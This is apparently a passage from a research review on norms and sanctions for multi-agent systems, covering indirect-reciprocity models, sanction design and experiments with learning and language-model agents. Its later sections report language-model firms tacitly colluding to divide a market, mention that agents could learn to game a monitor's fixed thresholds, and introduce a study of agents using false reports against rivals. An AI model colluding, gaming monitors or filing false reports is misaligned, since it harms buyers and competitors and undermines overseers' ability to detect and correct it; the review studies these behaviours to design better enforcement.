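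### Why the verdict has to be public

Labels are useful only if the people who act on them agree about what they mean. Imagine that a wholesaler gains 100 euros by delivering late to three restaurants, and that each restaurant's future business is worth 40 euros to it. If all three stop buying, the wholesaler loses 120 euros, which is more than it gained. If only two stop, it loses 80 euros and still profits. Changing supplier is a nuisance, so each restaurant wants to join the boycott only if it expects the others to join. If one restaurant counts the three days from the order and another counts from the payment, they may disagree about whether the delivery was late and never act together.

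In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) build a theory of law on coordination of this kind. Their model has no central enforcement, a condition they find in societies before the nation state and in many modern settings. Their examples include medieval Iceland and California during the gold rush. They show that collective punishment by individuals can deter wrongdoing on its own. The individuals need law to provide a third party's classification of which behaviour is wrongful. In a 2010 working paper with the same title, Hadfield and Weingast found that this classification can coordinate enforcement only if it is unambiguous.

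This is perhaps the best economic argument for using norms as standards of judgement. In the market, the body that classifies deliveries could publish a verdict on each one and leave the restaurants to respond. It would not need to control the sellers' agents or even collect fines. The argument is also a reason to prefer short, checkable norms to subtle ones, since a verdict that the restaurants interpret in different ways does not help them act together. A clear rule can still be unjust, so the argument does not guarantee that the classification is fair.

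### Rules for calling an agent good

The clearest mathematical example of a norm as a metric comes from the theory of indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. In the usual model, chance picks a donor and a recipient in each round, and the donor can pay a cost *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*. For example, a wholesaler with room in its van might spend 1 euro to carry a competitor's crate and save the competitor 5 euros. The two may never meet again, so the competitor may never be able to return the favour. But other agents hear what the wholesaler did, and they may use that to decide whether to help it when it needs help.

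Each agent's strategy has two parts, which *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* calls the action rule and the assessment rule. The action rule determines whom an agent helps. The assessment rule determines whether observers call the donor good or bad after each encounter, based on what the donor did and regardless of its reasons. The donor is still free to help or refuse.

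The table compares four well-known assessment rules.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Stern judging | Simple standing | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| helps a bad recipient | good | bad | good | bad |
| refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

Under image scoring, a donor's score depends only on whether it helps, whatever the recipient's reputation. A wholesaler that refuses to carry a cheat's crate therefore gets a bad score, even though it was punishing bad behaviour. Other agents then refuse to help the wholesaler and get bad scores too. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) explain in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* that this chain can continue indefinitely, so cooperation does not survive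 errors. An agent that wants to protect its score should help everyone, including cheats, which leaves cheats unpunished.

Stern judging solves this by taking the recipient's reputation into account. An agent earns a good reputation by refusing to help a cheat and loses it by helping one. In every encounter, one of the donor's two options earns a good reputation and the other a bad one, so a single correct move restores a lost reputation. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub note in *Stern-Judging* (2006) that one version of Kandori's labelling scheme amounts to the same rule.

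Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable. They let the verdict depend on the donor's action, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation. These make eight situations, each judged good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. An action rule covers four combinations of reputations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules and 256 × 16 = 4,096 strategies in all. Only eight of these strategies, now known as the "leading eight", sustained cooperation and resisted agents that never help. Under all eight, a donor earns a good reputation by helping a good recipient and a bad reputation by refusing one. A good donor that refuses a bad recipient keeps its good reputation. The eight differ in how they treat other dealings with bad recipients. Stern judging and simple standing belong to the group, but image scoring and shunning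 do not.

Pacheco and colleagues then tested rules against each other by simulating 64 tribes of 64 members, each tribe with its own assessment rule. When two tribes came into conflict, the richer one tended to win, and the loser's rule shifted towards the winner's. Across 500 simulations for each value of *b*, stern judging was the most successful rule. But the simulations assumed that each tribe shared one opinion of every member and that observers misjudged only one action in a thousand.

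### When observers disagree

Rare errors should not matter much if the deterrence condition is the whole story. Suppose that a bad reputation costs an agent one act of help before it recovers. Refusing to help then gains the agent *c*, the sanction is *b*, and helping pays when

*c* ≤ (*p* − *q*)*b*.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, *p* has to exceed *q* by only 0.2. Observers that misread 5 per cent of actions would call 95 per cent of wrongful refusals and 5 per cent of proper acts of help bad. The resulting gap of 0.9 should be ample.

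But the calculation leaves out disagreement between observers. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated agents that each kept a private list of who was good and bad. Each agent saw 90 per cent of other agents' encounters and misread 5 per cent of what it saw. Suppose one agent wrongly comes to believe that an honest seller is bad and refuses to help the seller. The agent thinks it has punished a cheat, but everyone else sees it refuse a good seller and calls it bad. Agents that disagree about these two will also disagree about anyone who deals with them, so one misreading can divide the whole group.

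In a mixed population, agents using stern judging ended up assigning reputations at random, so they could not tell a helpful agent from one that never helped. This made *p* and *q* equal, so no benefit could be large enough to satisfy the condition. Under another of the leading eight, known as "judging", everybody ended up with a bad reputation. Four of the eight, including stern judging, gave a good reputation to between 31 and 50 per cent of the agents that never help, on average. Under these rules, a bad agent becomes good by refusing to help another bad agent, so agents that never help can gain good reputations by refusing one another.

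Hilbe and colleagues also let 50 agents copy strategies that earned more. In each test, agents could choose from three strategies: one of the leading eight rules, always helping, or never helping. When the rule was stern judging, almost all agents ended up never helping. The only rule to dominate was "consistent standing", which agents used 89 per cent of the time. It resembles stern judging, except that a bad donor should help a bad recipient. Even with the rules that survived, cooperation typically stayed below 70 per cent.

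Okada and colleagues compared private opinions with a public system in which everyone shared the same opinion of each agent. They started with 100 agents that all used the same rule and recorded how often agents that never help were still a minority after 100 generations. One of the rules they tested, "staying", leaves a donor's reputation unchanged when the recipient has a bad reputation.

| Rule | Stable with public verdicts | Stable with private opinions |
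|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 75% | 72% |
| Simple standing | 100% | 77% |
| Stern judging | 100% | 9% |
| Shunning | 100% | 35% |
| Staying | 100% | 97% |

Stern judging failed with private opinions even when every agent could see every encounter, so a lack of information did not cause the failure. The tolerant rules did much better. Under the staying rule, when cooperation survived, agents helped about 95 per cent of the time, slightly more than when verdicts were public.

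This looks far more encouraging than Hilbe and colleagues' finding that agents used staying only 24 per cent of the time, but the two studies measured different things. Okada and colleagues started with a cooperative population and watched it for a limited period, whereas Hilbe and colleagues calculated how often each strategy would prevail in the long run, after many invasions and recoveries. When Okada and colleagues ran their simulations for longer, cooperation eventually collapsed under the tolerant rules as well. In both studies, strict rules need a shared opinion.

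A public verdict can help even if it is no more accurate than a private one. If the market wrongly marks a seller as bad, everyone shares the mistake, so nobody takes a refusal to deal with that seller for misconduct. Independent errors are still better for catching violators, but shared errors do less harm when people have to coordinate their response. A market can have both advantages if several monitors examine the evidence and the market publishes one verdict.

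Replacing the choice between good and bad reputations with a graded score may also help. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) study this in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* and find that it can keep cooperation stable when information is imperfect. Theorists are still working out when cooperation withstands noise, for instance in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025). Researchers also use the leading eight to test new methods. The experiments in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) include two of them as opponents, one strict and one lenient, both in their original form and with continuous reputations.

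### Last orders and new names

All these models need a future in which agents can lose something. Suppose that a wholesaler with a bad reputation loses 5 euros on every later order, and that after each order there is a probability *δ* that another will follow. The expected loss is

*s* = 5*δ* + 5*δ*² + 5*δ*³ + … = 5*δ* / (1 − *δ*).

If *δ* is 0.9, the loss is 45 euros. With a 40 per cent chance of detection and no false accusations, the expected sanction is 18 euros, too little to deter a violation worth 20. If *δ* is 0.95, the loss is 95 euros and the expected sanction is 38, which is enough to deter it. An agent on its last order, or one that visits the market only once, has no future trade to lose, so the market needs a sanction that does not depend on reputation, such as keeping a deposit.

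The agent also has to remain identifiable. Friedman and Resnick point out in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* that people on the internet can easily escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity. If a fresh start costs *k* euros, no loss of reputation can cost an agent more than *k*. If a violation is worth 20 euros and has a 40 per cent chance of being detected, a sanction has to cost the agent at least 20 / 0.4 = 50 euros to deter it, so a fresh start must cost at least that much too.

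One way to deter people from taking new identities is to treat all newcomers badly until they have proved themselves. This also hurts honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group whose members come and go, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues". The proof applies to groups in which new names are freely available. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on their work, also covers charging for identities and binding people to a single one.

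Software makes the problem worse, because copying an agent and giving it a new name takes almost no effort. A market's operator can attach reputations to principals instead of agents, so that the wholesaler keeps its record when it replaces its program. The operator then has to watch for wholesalers that register a new company to escape a bad record.

### Agents that do not respond, and norms that should not last

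The deterrence condition assumes an agent that weighs costs and benefits. An agent with a faulty calendar will deliver late whatever the fine. The fine may still prompt the wholesaler, which pays it, to repair the agent, but this takes longer and depends on the wholesaler finding the fault. Experiments are needed to establish whether agents built on language models weigh sanctions as the game-theoretic models assume.

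Punishing must also be worthwhile for those who do it. A restaurant may keep buying cheap glasses from a seller who delivers late, and hope that its competitors will punish the seller instead. Under a public system of verdicts, this free-riding shifts to funding the system. Okada and colleagues note that observing conduct and broadcasting judgements cost money, and that some members will try to benefit without paying their share.

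Even when every assumption holds, agents may sustain a bad norm. With public verdicts, shunning was stable in every one of the simulations by Okada and colleagues, yet agents helped only about 56 per cent of the time. Anyone who dealt with a bad agent was judged bad, whatever they did, so few agents had good reputations. An operator that looked only at stability would have rated shunning as highly as simple standing, under which agents helped 94 per cent of the time.

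A norm can also benefit the group that enforces it at everyone else's expense. Suppose the market's wholesalers agree on a minimum price for glasses, call any seller that undercuts it bad, and refuse to carry that seller's crates. If undercutting gains a seller 20 euros, the others notice it 40 per cent of the time, and their refusals cost the seller 60 euros, the expected sanction is again 24 euros, which is more than the seller would gain. Under stern judging, a wholesaler that helped the cheaper seller would also lose its good reputation. If every wholesaler complied, the norm would judge them all good even though restaurants were still paying too much.

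## Design studies: what should follow a judgement

In the game-theoretic models, the response to a violation is a single number, the amount the violator loses through a sanction. A market needs a wider range of responses. Suppose four wholesalers each deliver glasses a day late. The first has an agent with a faulty calendar, the second served a richer customer first, and the third lent its van to carry flood victims to hospital. The fourth believes that the three-day deadline makes drivers skip their rest, and says so publicly. All four receive the same verdict, but a fine makes sense in perhaps two of the cases. The faulty calendar needs to be repaired, and if the complaint about drivers is true, the norm needs to be changed.

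Several research groups have designed procedures for choosing how to respond to a judgement, mostly through argument and invented examples, and in one case by writing software. This work can show that a design is coherent or that engineers can build it. It doesn't show that a design works better than a simpler alternative, such as a fixed fine, because none of the studies compares the two.

### Who can call whom to account

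In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, Chopra and Singh (2021) define accountability as a relation in which one party has the standing to call on another to explain what it did. This standing comes from an expectation that their organisation recognises as legitimate. For example, a group may have a convention that the last person to leave a meeting switches off the lights. That person has to answer for lights left on only once the group declares the convention a rule. Similarly, the restaurant can call the wholesaler to account for late glasses because the market recognises the delivery norm, but a rival restaurant that never placed an order has no such standing.

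Accountability differs from traceability, which *The Thing Itself Speaks* (Chopra and Singh, 2014) describes as being able to tell who did an action. The courier's log may show which van carried the crate even though nobody has to explain the delay. Conversely, a hospital owes a patient an explanation for leaked records even if no log shows who leaked them. Accountability also differs from punishment, since Don, the nurse, might earn praise for a violation. An organisation that wants a penalty can add it as a separate norm, for example by committing itself to demote any head nurse who fails to report a free bed.

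The example of the free bed comes from a real hospital with 501 beds, where two other researchers had studied how patients moved from the emergency department to a ward. Nurses sometimes did not report that a bed was free, because a new patient near the end of a shift meant an hour of cumbersome work. Patients also arrived with incomplete laboratory tests, which the emergency department's head nurse did not consider her department's responsibility. Chopra and Singh propose that the ward commit to reporting each bed as soon as it is free, and that the emergency department commit to completing the tests. They would also let employees decline assignments beyond their capacity, since overwork is a legitimate reason for falling short. They did not try these changes in the hospital, and they acknowledge that a commitment does not guarantee compliance, though it does mean the hospital knows whom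 to ask for an explanation.

### An inquiry after an earthquake

In these proposals, people and organisations give the explanations. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want software agents to give and demand them too. They first had to define accountability, of which one review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations found 113 different conceptions. They adopt a three-phase process in which the party under scrutiny reports what it did, the two sides debate the report, and the questioner reaches a judgement. The judgement may lead to a sanction, compensation, correction of the failure, or measures to prevent a repetition.

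Their example is an invented rescue operation in which robots and drones from several countries work under a human operator. A supply robot is heading for an area where another robot is rescuing casualties. The route is too narrow for both, so the supply robot agrees to a detour that adds an hour. On the way, an obstacle missing from its map delays the delivery by several more hours. Meanwhile, the condition of the wounded gets much worse.

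The operator asks for an account. The supply robot submits its planned route and says that the rescue robot was in the way, and the rescue robot explains that it was on a high-priority mission. The operator then asks why the supply robot did not request a special mapping flight. It replies that a norm allows such requests only for missions with a priority above 5, and only if the map is at least a day old. The mission's priority was high enough, but the map was only two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour for earthquakes and sends a large drone with the missing supplies. The operator also tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance and fly more often for a week.

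A few days later, several mapping drones stop working. The operator's supervisor traces the failures to the postponed maintenance and finds that the operator never consulted a technician. From then on, operators have to consult one.

The supply robot had followed the mapping norm, so a monitor that checked only for violations would not have flagged its decision. The inquiry, which began because of a bad outcome, found that the norm itself was bad. The resulting remedy caused the next failure, and the person who had ordered it then had to answer for that failure. But the story is fictional, and every robot in it tells the truth and has kept the records it needs. A real agent has to decide what to record before it knows what anyone will ask. Cranefield and Oren list this as an unsolved problem, along with how agents should conduct the debate.

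### Kinds of sanction

If an inquiry does end in a sanction, there are many kinds to choose from. *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) classifies them along six dimensions. Its example is an imaginary electricity market in which three neighbours, John, Joseph and Mary, sell power from their solar panels. A broker pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to sellers who supply at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and 2 cents to those who supply less, so the neighbours agree to pool at least 350 each. Then Mary's panels break down because she has not had them serviced as the manufacturer recommends. If she supplies nothing and the others supply 350 each, John and Joseph's combined income falls from 35 dollars to 14.

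| Dimension | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance or enablement | John and Joseph advise Mary to have her panels serviced regularly (guidance) |
| Issuer | formal or informal | The regulator fines an energy provider 1 to 5 per cent of its monthly profit after a power cut (formal) |
| Locus | directed at oneself or at others | Mary blames herself for the breakdown (oneself) |
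| Mode | direct or indirect | John and Joseph tell other consumers that Mary is unreliable, so that they may avoid her (indirect) |
| Polarity | positive or negative | Joseph and Mary thank George, who takes John's place the following year (positive) |
| Discernability | noticeable or unnoticeable to the target | John and Joseph quietly trust Mary less (unnoticeable) |

These distinctions affect what a sanction can achieve. A fine and a suspension both cost a seller money, but a suspension also protects customers while it lasts. Nardin and colleagues distinguish such incapacitation from regimentation because incapacitation is temporary. If a regulator bars a broker from new contracts for 30 days, the broker can misbehave again when the ban ends. An unnoticeable sanction lowers the risk of retaliation, but the target cannot easily connect the sanction with its own behaviour, which makes it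 a poor way to get a faulty calendar repaired.

### Choosing a sanction and checking its effect

Nardin and colleagues divide the work of sanctioning among five roles, which one body can fill or many agents can share:

- The Detector notices that somebody has complied with a norm or violated it.
- The Evaluator decides whether to respond, and how.
- The Executor carries out the sanction.
- The Controller records the sanction and watches its effect.
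- The Legislator uses these records to revise the norms and the sanctions.

The Evaluator has discretion over whether and how to sanction. John has had good experiences with Mary, so he treats her breakdown as an exception and does nothing. Joseph has no history with her, so he looks at what others usually do in such cases and tells people that she is unreliable. He then checks whether his warning has kept others from working with her and, if so, rates this sanction more highly for the future. That is an odd measure of success, because it shows whether the warning hurt Mary rather than whether she now looks after her panels.

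Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) turned part of this model into software in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*. In their programming language, a designer writes the rules for sanctions separately from the norms. In one example, an agent has three seconds to complete a task. If it fails, it is fined unless there is an emergency. Another agent must then collect the fine within two seconds or face removal from the system. The same violation can therefore have different consequences without changing the norm.

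Yan and colleagues also programmed agents for a yoghurt-bottling plant, where the norm governs how much liquid goes into each bottle. If the agent that controls a valve has a poor record, the filling station's agent tells it to adjust its estimate of the flow. After three violations in a row, the valve has to clean itself. After five, the plant's agent stops sending orders to the station and requests a repair by a human. These sanctions resemble maintenance more than punishment, which suits a machine. The software leaves out the Controller and the Legislator, and Yan and colleagues have not yet tested it in the real plant. Their work shows that engineers can build the parts that detect, decide and execute, at least where one operator runs all the agents.

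### Four ways to disobey

The emergency rule needs a way to decide which reasons count. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal. It defines disobedience as intentional violation and distinguishes four types, each with its own response.

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner, and counts on nobody noticing | A sanction, and an audit that may improve the monitoring |
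| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | A record of the violation, but a reduced sanction or none |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post breast self-examination videos that break a platform's ban on explicit images, and accept that it will ban them | A sanction, and a record of the protest for those who review the norms |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that the rich need not care about fines | A sanction, and no say in reform, though the penalties may need review |

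Unintentional violations are a separate category and usually call for a milder response and clearer information about the norms. The argument an agent gives for its violation helps to classify the case. A justification is a reason not to sanction the agent, and an excuse is a reason why it could not comply. In civil disobedience, the agent explains why the norm should change.

The procedure has three stages. Monitoring establishes which norms applied and whether the agent broke any. Assessment assigns each violation to exactly one type and records any later correction. Dispatch sends the case to the matching response. Slavkovik and colleagues separate the norms from the enforcement policy, which lists the sanctions and the arguments the institution accepts. The taxi's dash to hospital therefore stays on record as a violation even though nobody pays a fine. A market that worked this way could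 excuse a late seller and still keep accurate figures on punctuality.

The institution cannot observe an agent's intentions, so it relies on the agent's statements and the evidence. A violation counts as civil disobedience if the agent declares it publicly, gives an explanation that survives checking, states an aim of reform and is willing to accept the sanction. It counts as trolling if the agent gives no reasons and shows signs of provocation, such as boasting. Any other violation counts as direct. A wholesaler who delivered late because its calendar failed, but who cannot show this, would therefore be classed with one who delivered late for profit.

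Slavkovik and colleagues also model the agent's side of the decision. In the activists' case, the agent compares an open protest with obeying. It gives the reasons that count against obeying a total weight of 5 (2 for public health, 2 for the chance of reform and 1 for taking an honest stance). The reasons in favour of obeying weigh 4 (2 for keeping the account and 2 for upholding respect for norms). Since

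5 > 4,

the agent concludes that it must protest rather than obey. If it cared slightly more about its account and gave that a 3, the totals would be equal and the protest would be acceptable but no longer required. The weights are invented, so the example shows how such an agent could reason and not what a real one would do.

An operator could avoid all this work by making violations impossible, which is often easy in software. Slavkovik and colleagues warn against replacing norms with constraints just because it is easier, arguing that taking away people's ability to break a norm can violate their basic rights and make society less safe. They give little support for the claim about rights, but the taxi illustrates the claim about safety, since a car that cannot exceed the speed limit cannot hurry to a hospital. Prevention also removes the information that violations provide. Frequent unintentional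 violations suggest that people do not know the norms, and open disobedience may reveal a norm that no longer serves its purpose. If the platform's software blocked every forbidden image before it appeared, the activists could not protest in this way.

### The Ocean Observatories Initiative

Violations could not be made impossible in much of the Ocean Observatories Initiative, the research network for which Singh designed a system of norms. Its planners expected thousands of participants and tens of thousands of instruments, such as underwater gliders and buoys. The network would not own most of the equipment it helped people share, and its members were peers without authority over one another. Singh notes that people in such systems settled their arrangements "by phone call", which would not work on this scale.

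Singh's design divides the norms by what the network can control. Software blocks any unauthorised action inside the network. Outside it, where a borrower may have an instrument in hand or data ready to publish, the design relies on prohibitions, each with a sanction.

Complaints pass through organisations. Suppose Ryzard, from a laboratory in Monterey, misuses an instrument belonging to Bejan, from the Chesapeake laboratory. Bejan complains to Chesapeake, which passes the complaint to a body that both laboratories have joined. That body forwards it to Monterey, which can sanction Ryzard or risk expulsion from the body. Neither Bejan nor Chesapeake needs power over Ryzard. The arrangement works only if Monterey values its membership more than protecting Ryzard.

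In another of Singh's scenarios, a severe algae bloom develops out of sight beneath the surface of Chesapeake Bay. A researcher tells the press without the collaborators' agreement, which violates a prohibition on sharing data. The sanctioning process clears the researcher because the violation was necessary to protect public health and safety. The Chesapeake organisation then changes its policy on sanctions to allow for such threats.

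The prohibition stays in force. Slavkovik and colleagues would call this a justified exception, which leads to a new enforcement policy rather than a new norm. Singh contrasts it with a case where the same kind of prohibition stops collaborators from delivering data to their research sponsors. The collaborators amend the prohibition because the conflict would arise in every project with such a sponsor, not just in an emergency. An anonymous tip about the algae would be harder to classify, because civil disobedience requires a public declaration. Slavkovik and colleagues leave whistleblowing out of their scheme because they consider it specific to privacy.

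The Ocean Observatories Initiative is real, but the algae bloom and the complaint against Ryzard are hypothetical. Singh's colleagues built only small prototypes of the design, and Singh concedes that its procedure for settling disputes is less well defined than the rest. The case shows that one set of concepts can describe loans, complaints and pardons in a large organisation, but not how often researchers would complain or whether they would accept the outcome.

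### Agents that do not remember

Ryzard would presumably remember losing access to an instrument, but some software agents keep no memory between sessions. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for a knowledge base that many agents maintain together, has sanctions that escalate from warnings to limits on how often an agent may act, then to suspended privileges and bans. An agent can't learn from a warning it forgets, but limiting its activity still slows the damage, and the sanction can alert its operator. The system also lets agents and their operators look up the rules and any current sanctions, so an agent without a memory can check its status at the start of each session.

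*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a similar escalation for agents that collude. An operator can reject an agent's output and make it try again under tighter restrictions, give it fewer high-value transactions, or exclude it. The penalties grow when violations recur or when the operator is more confident that they happened. Tying severity to confidence makes sense where monitors make mistakes, because a false alarm then leads to a lighter penalty.

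### Invented excuses, slow reviews and unequal treatment

Any institution that accepts justifications gives agents a reason to invent them. Slavkovik and colleagues require at least that the argument be relevant, fit the recorded account and not conflict with reliable evidence. A false story passes this test if nobody has evidence against it, which weakens deterrence. The seller in the earlier example would gain 20 euros by delivering late but faces an expected sanction of 24. If invented justifications let more than one in six detected violators escape punishment, the expected sanction falls below 20 euros and late delivery becomes profitable.

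The market could demand positive evidence, such as the hospital's record that the van arrived with flood victims, but some honest sellers would have none. For sellers who blame bad luck, Cranefield and Oren suggest a comparison with best practice. A city that built its drains for a once-in-twenty-years storm can defend itself after a once-in-a-century flood if other cities build to the same standard. Likewise, a wholesaler that blamed a breakdown might have to show that it had serviced its van as often as other sellers do. Accusations need checking too. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* suggests weighting reports against direct rivals differently from reports against distant agents.

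All this checking takes time. If a market handles 10,000 orders a month, 5 per cent are late and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 250 hours a month. If sellers contest a tenth of these cases and the market reviews only those, the reviews take 25 hours, but sellers who do not know how to contest a verdict are penalised for violations they could have justified. Slavkovik and colleagues assume that the institution never errs and leave appeals to future work, but appeals would take more time still. Cranefield and Oren also foresee a growing bureaucracy, as each inquiry adds a rule that everyone has to follow. In their scenario, the supervisor makes every drone use a new battery check after one falls from the sky in cold weather, although arguably only drones from warm countries needed it.

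Discretion also makes outcomes harder to predict, as John's and Joseph's different reactions to Mary show. Nardin and colleagues cite experiments in which people decided whether to punish partly by how valuable the offender was to them. A large wholesaler might therefore escape sanctions that a small one would face. The market can reduce this risk by publishing its enforcement policy and following its earlier decisions, but agents can use a published list of accepted justifications to choose which excuses to invent. The market can at least keep discretion out of the verdict by publishing the violation and the pardon separately. Restaurants will then still agree that the glasses were late, and each can decide whether the reason matters for its next order.

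## Controlled experiments: learning agents and language-model agents under norms

Experimenters can run the same agents through the same game with and without a norm to test whether they respond to sanctions as the game-theoretic models assume. Earlier experiments used programs that learned everything by trial and error. Recent ones use language models, which can read a rule but also start with tendencies from their training.

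### Learning to punish

In reinforcement learning, a program starts by acting more or less at random and learns to repeat whatever earns it rewards. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, put groups of these programs, called agents, in a simulated field where 24 colours of berry grow. Each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 time steps, and from then on every berry is worth 1 point to the poisoned agent. The agent has eaten many other berries by then, so it struggles to learn which one harmed it.

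Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. Some groups played with no further rules. In others, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one was marked by a change of colour that only the other agents could see, and whoever hit it received 35 points, a net gain of 15. A third set of groups had a second taboo, on a harmless berry. An agent that hit an unmarked target still lost 20 points, so firing raised the shooter's expected score only if the probability that the target was marked was above 20/35, or 57 per cent.

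The taboo on the poisonous berry helped agents to avoid it. More surprisingly, agents that also had the pointless taboo learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues suggest that the extra rule gave them more violations to practise on. In the later journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the pointless taboo also raised overall returns.

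However, the game makes enforcement easy. It marks every violator without error and rewards whoever punishes one, whereas a restaurant that boycotts a late wholesaler bears the cost itself. The agents also never have to decide what counts as wrong. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) addresses that problem with agents that learn from public punishments to classify conduct as approved or disapproved.

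### A written prohibition against a schedule of fines

The easiest way to apply a norm to a language model is to write it into the model's instructions. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough to stop two firms from dividing a market between them.

The game is a Cournot market, named after the nineteenth-century economist who first described it. Firms choose how much to produce, and the total determines the price. Here a language model runs each of two firms, and both firms can make two products, up to 100 units in all per round. If *Q* is the total output of a product, its price is

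price = *α* − *Q* / *β*.

The set-up follows a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, who used *α* = 100 and *β* = 2 and gave each firm one product that it could make for $40 a unit and one that cost it $50. Two competing firms will each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, sell both at about $63, and earn about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, it can make 60 units, sell them at $70 and earn $1,800. The firms cannot talk to each other and nobody suggests this arrangement to them, but Lin and colleagues found that language models often arrived at it.

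Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes:

- In the ungoverned regime, the firms' only instruction was to maximise long-run profit.
- In the "constitutional" regime, the prompt also contained a fixed text that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. It warned that decisions might be monitored, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored it.
- In the "institutional" regime, a monitoring program checked the public record of each round, and a second program applied a published ladder of sanctions.

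The monitor used fixed thresholds and no language model. It checked for firms that changed their output together or kept nearly identical outputs for many rounds, products that one firm dominated, and firms that concentrated on one product. A suspect firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension of a few rounds. After two clean rounds, it received a credit towards a lower fine.

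The researchers set these penalties with game theory's deterrence condition in mind, in a version that leaves out false accusations. In the example above, a firm gains about $356 a round by dividing the market, and the lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. A firm fined in more than 56 per cent of rounds would therefore lose more than it gained.

They measured collusion by how far each market's concentration and each firm's specialisation exceeded the competitive level, and graded the excess from tier 0 (no evidence) to tier 4 (severe). Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. It is 1 when one firm makes all of a product and about 0.54 in the competitive outcome above. When firms divide the market completely, concentration is 86 per cent above the competitive level, which puts it in tier 4.

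The experiment used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which makes six pairings. Each regime had 15 runs per pairing, or 90 runs in total.

| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
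| Runs in tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The institutional regime lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. If the regimes were equivalent, the chance of all six changing in the same direction would be 1 in 32, which is the strongest evidence six pairings can give. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

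The threat of sanctions did not make the firms behave from the start. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It acted in 81 of the 90 runs, and its first action came, on average, in about the fifth round. Any improvement came mostly in markets where the program had already acted.

### Fines or advice?

The firms under the institutional regime faced fines, but they also received a notice every round. It listed what the monitor was looking for, the firm's own status, the penalties it had paid and its rival's status. It also gave instructions for recovering good standing, beginning with "Diversify across commodities". Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the result to the fines, but the notices may also have contributed.

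Firms under the written prohibition received no fines or notices. They read the same general text every round and never learned whether anyone thought they were breaking it. The two regimes therefore differ in fines, feedback and how specific the instructions are, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. Separating them would require one group of firms that received notices but paid no fines, and another that paid fines without receiving notices. If notices alone achieve most of the improvement, publishing verdicts may be enough for a market operator, but if the fines are essential, the operator needs the power to fine sellers.

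The measure of success is also very close to the advice, because the notices tell firms to diversify and the collusion tier mostly records whether they have. If each firm in the example made 30 units of each product, both products would sell for $70, as in a divided market, and each firm would earn $1,500, still more than it earns by competing. Yet the market would be in tier 0, since neither firm specialises and each has half of the sales. The monitor might flag the matching outputs, but the tier would show no collusion. The profit figures do not settle whether buyers were better off either. Total profit was 16 per cent lower than in the ungoverned runs, but part of that drop is the fines.

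The main finding still holds, because the ungoverned firms did divide the market and the governed ones largely stopped. But the experiment supports using monitoring, notices and sanctions together, against one particular kind of collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds.

### False reports

The monitor in the Cournot market could observe everything relevant. Many platforms instead rely on participants to report one another, which lets participants use reports to harm their competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt studied how language models use this ability to report.

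The experiments use three simulated environments. In one, 16 to 64 agents advertise products on a social network and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users, under rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and five simulated users pick the better answer, under rules adapted from OpenAI's policies. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fish in a lake that starts with 3,000 fish, and the fishery collapses if fewer than 100 are left. The fishing rules come from the United Nations code for responsible fisheries. Each run lasts up to 15 rounds.

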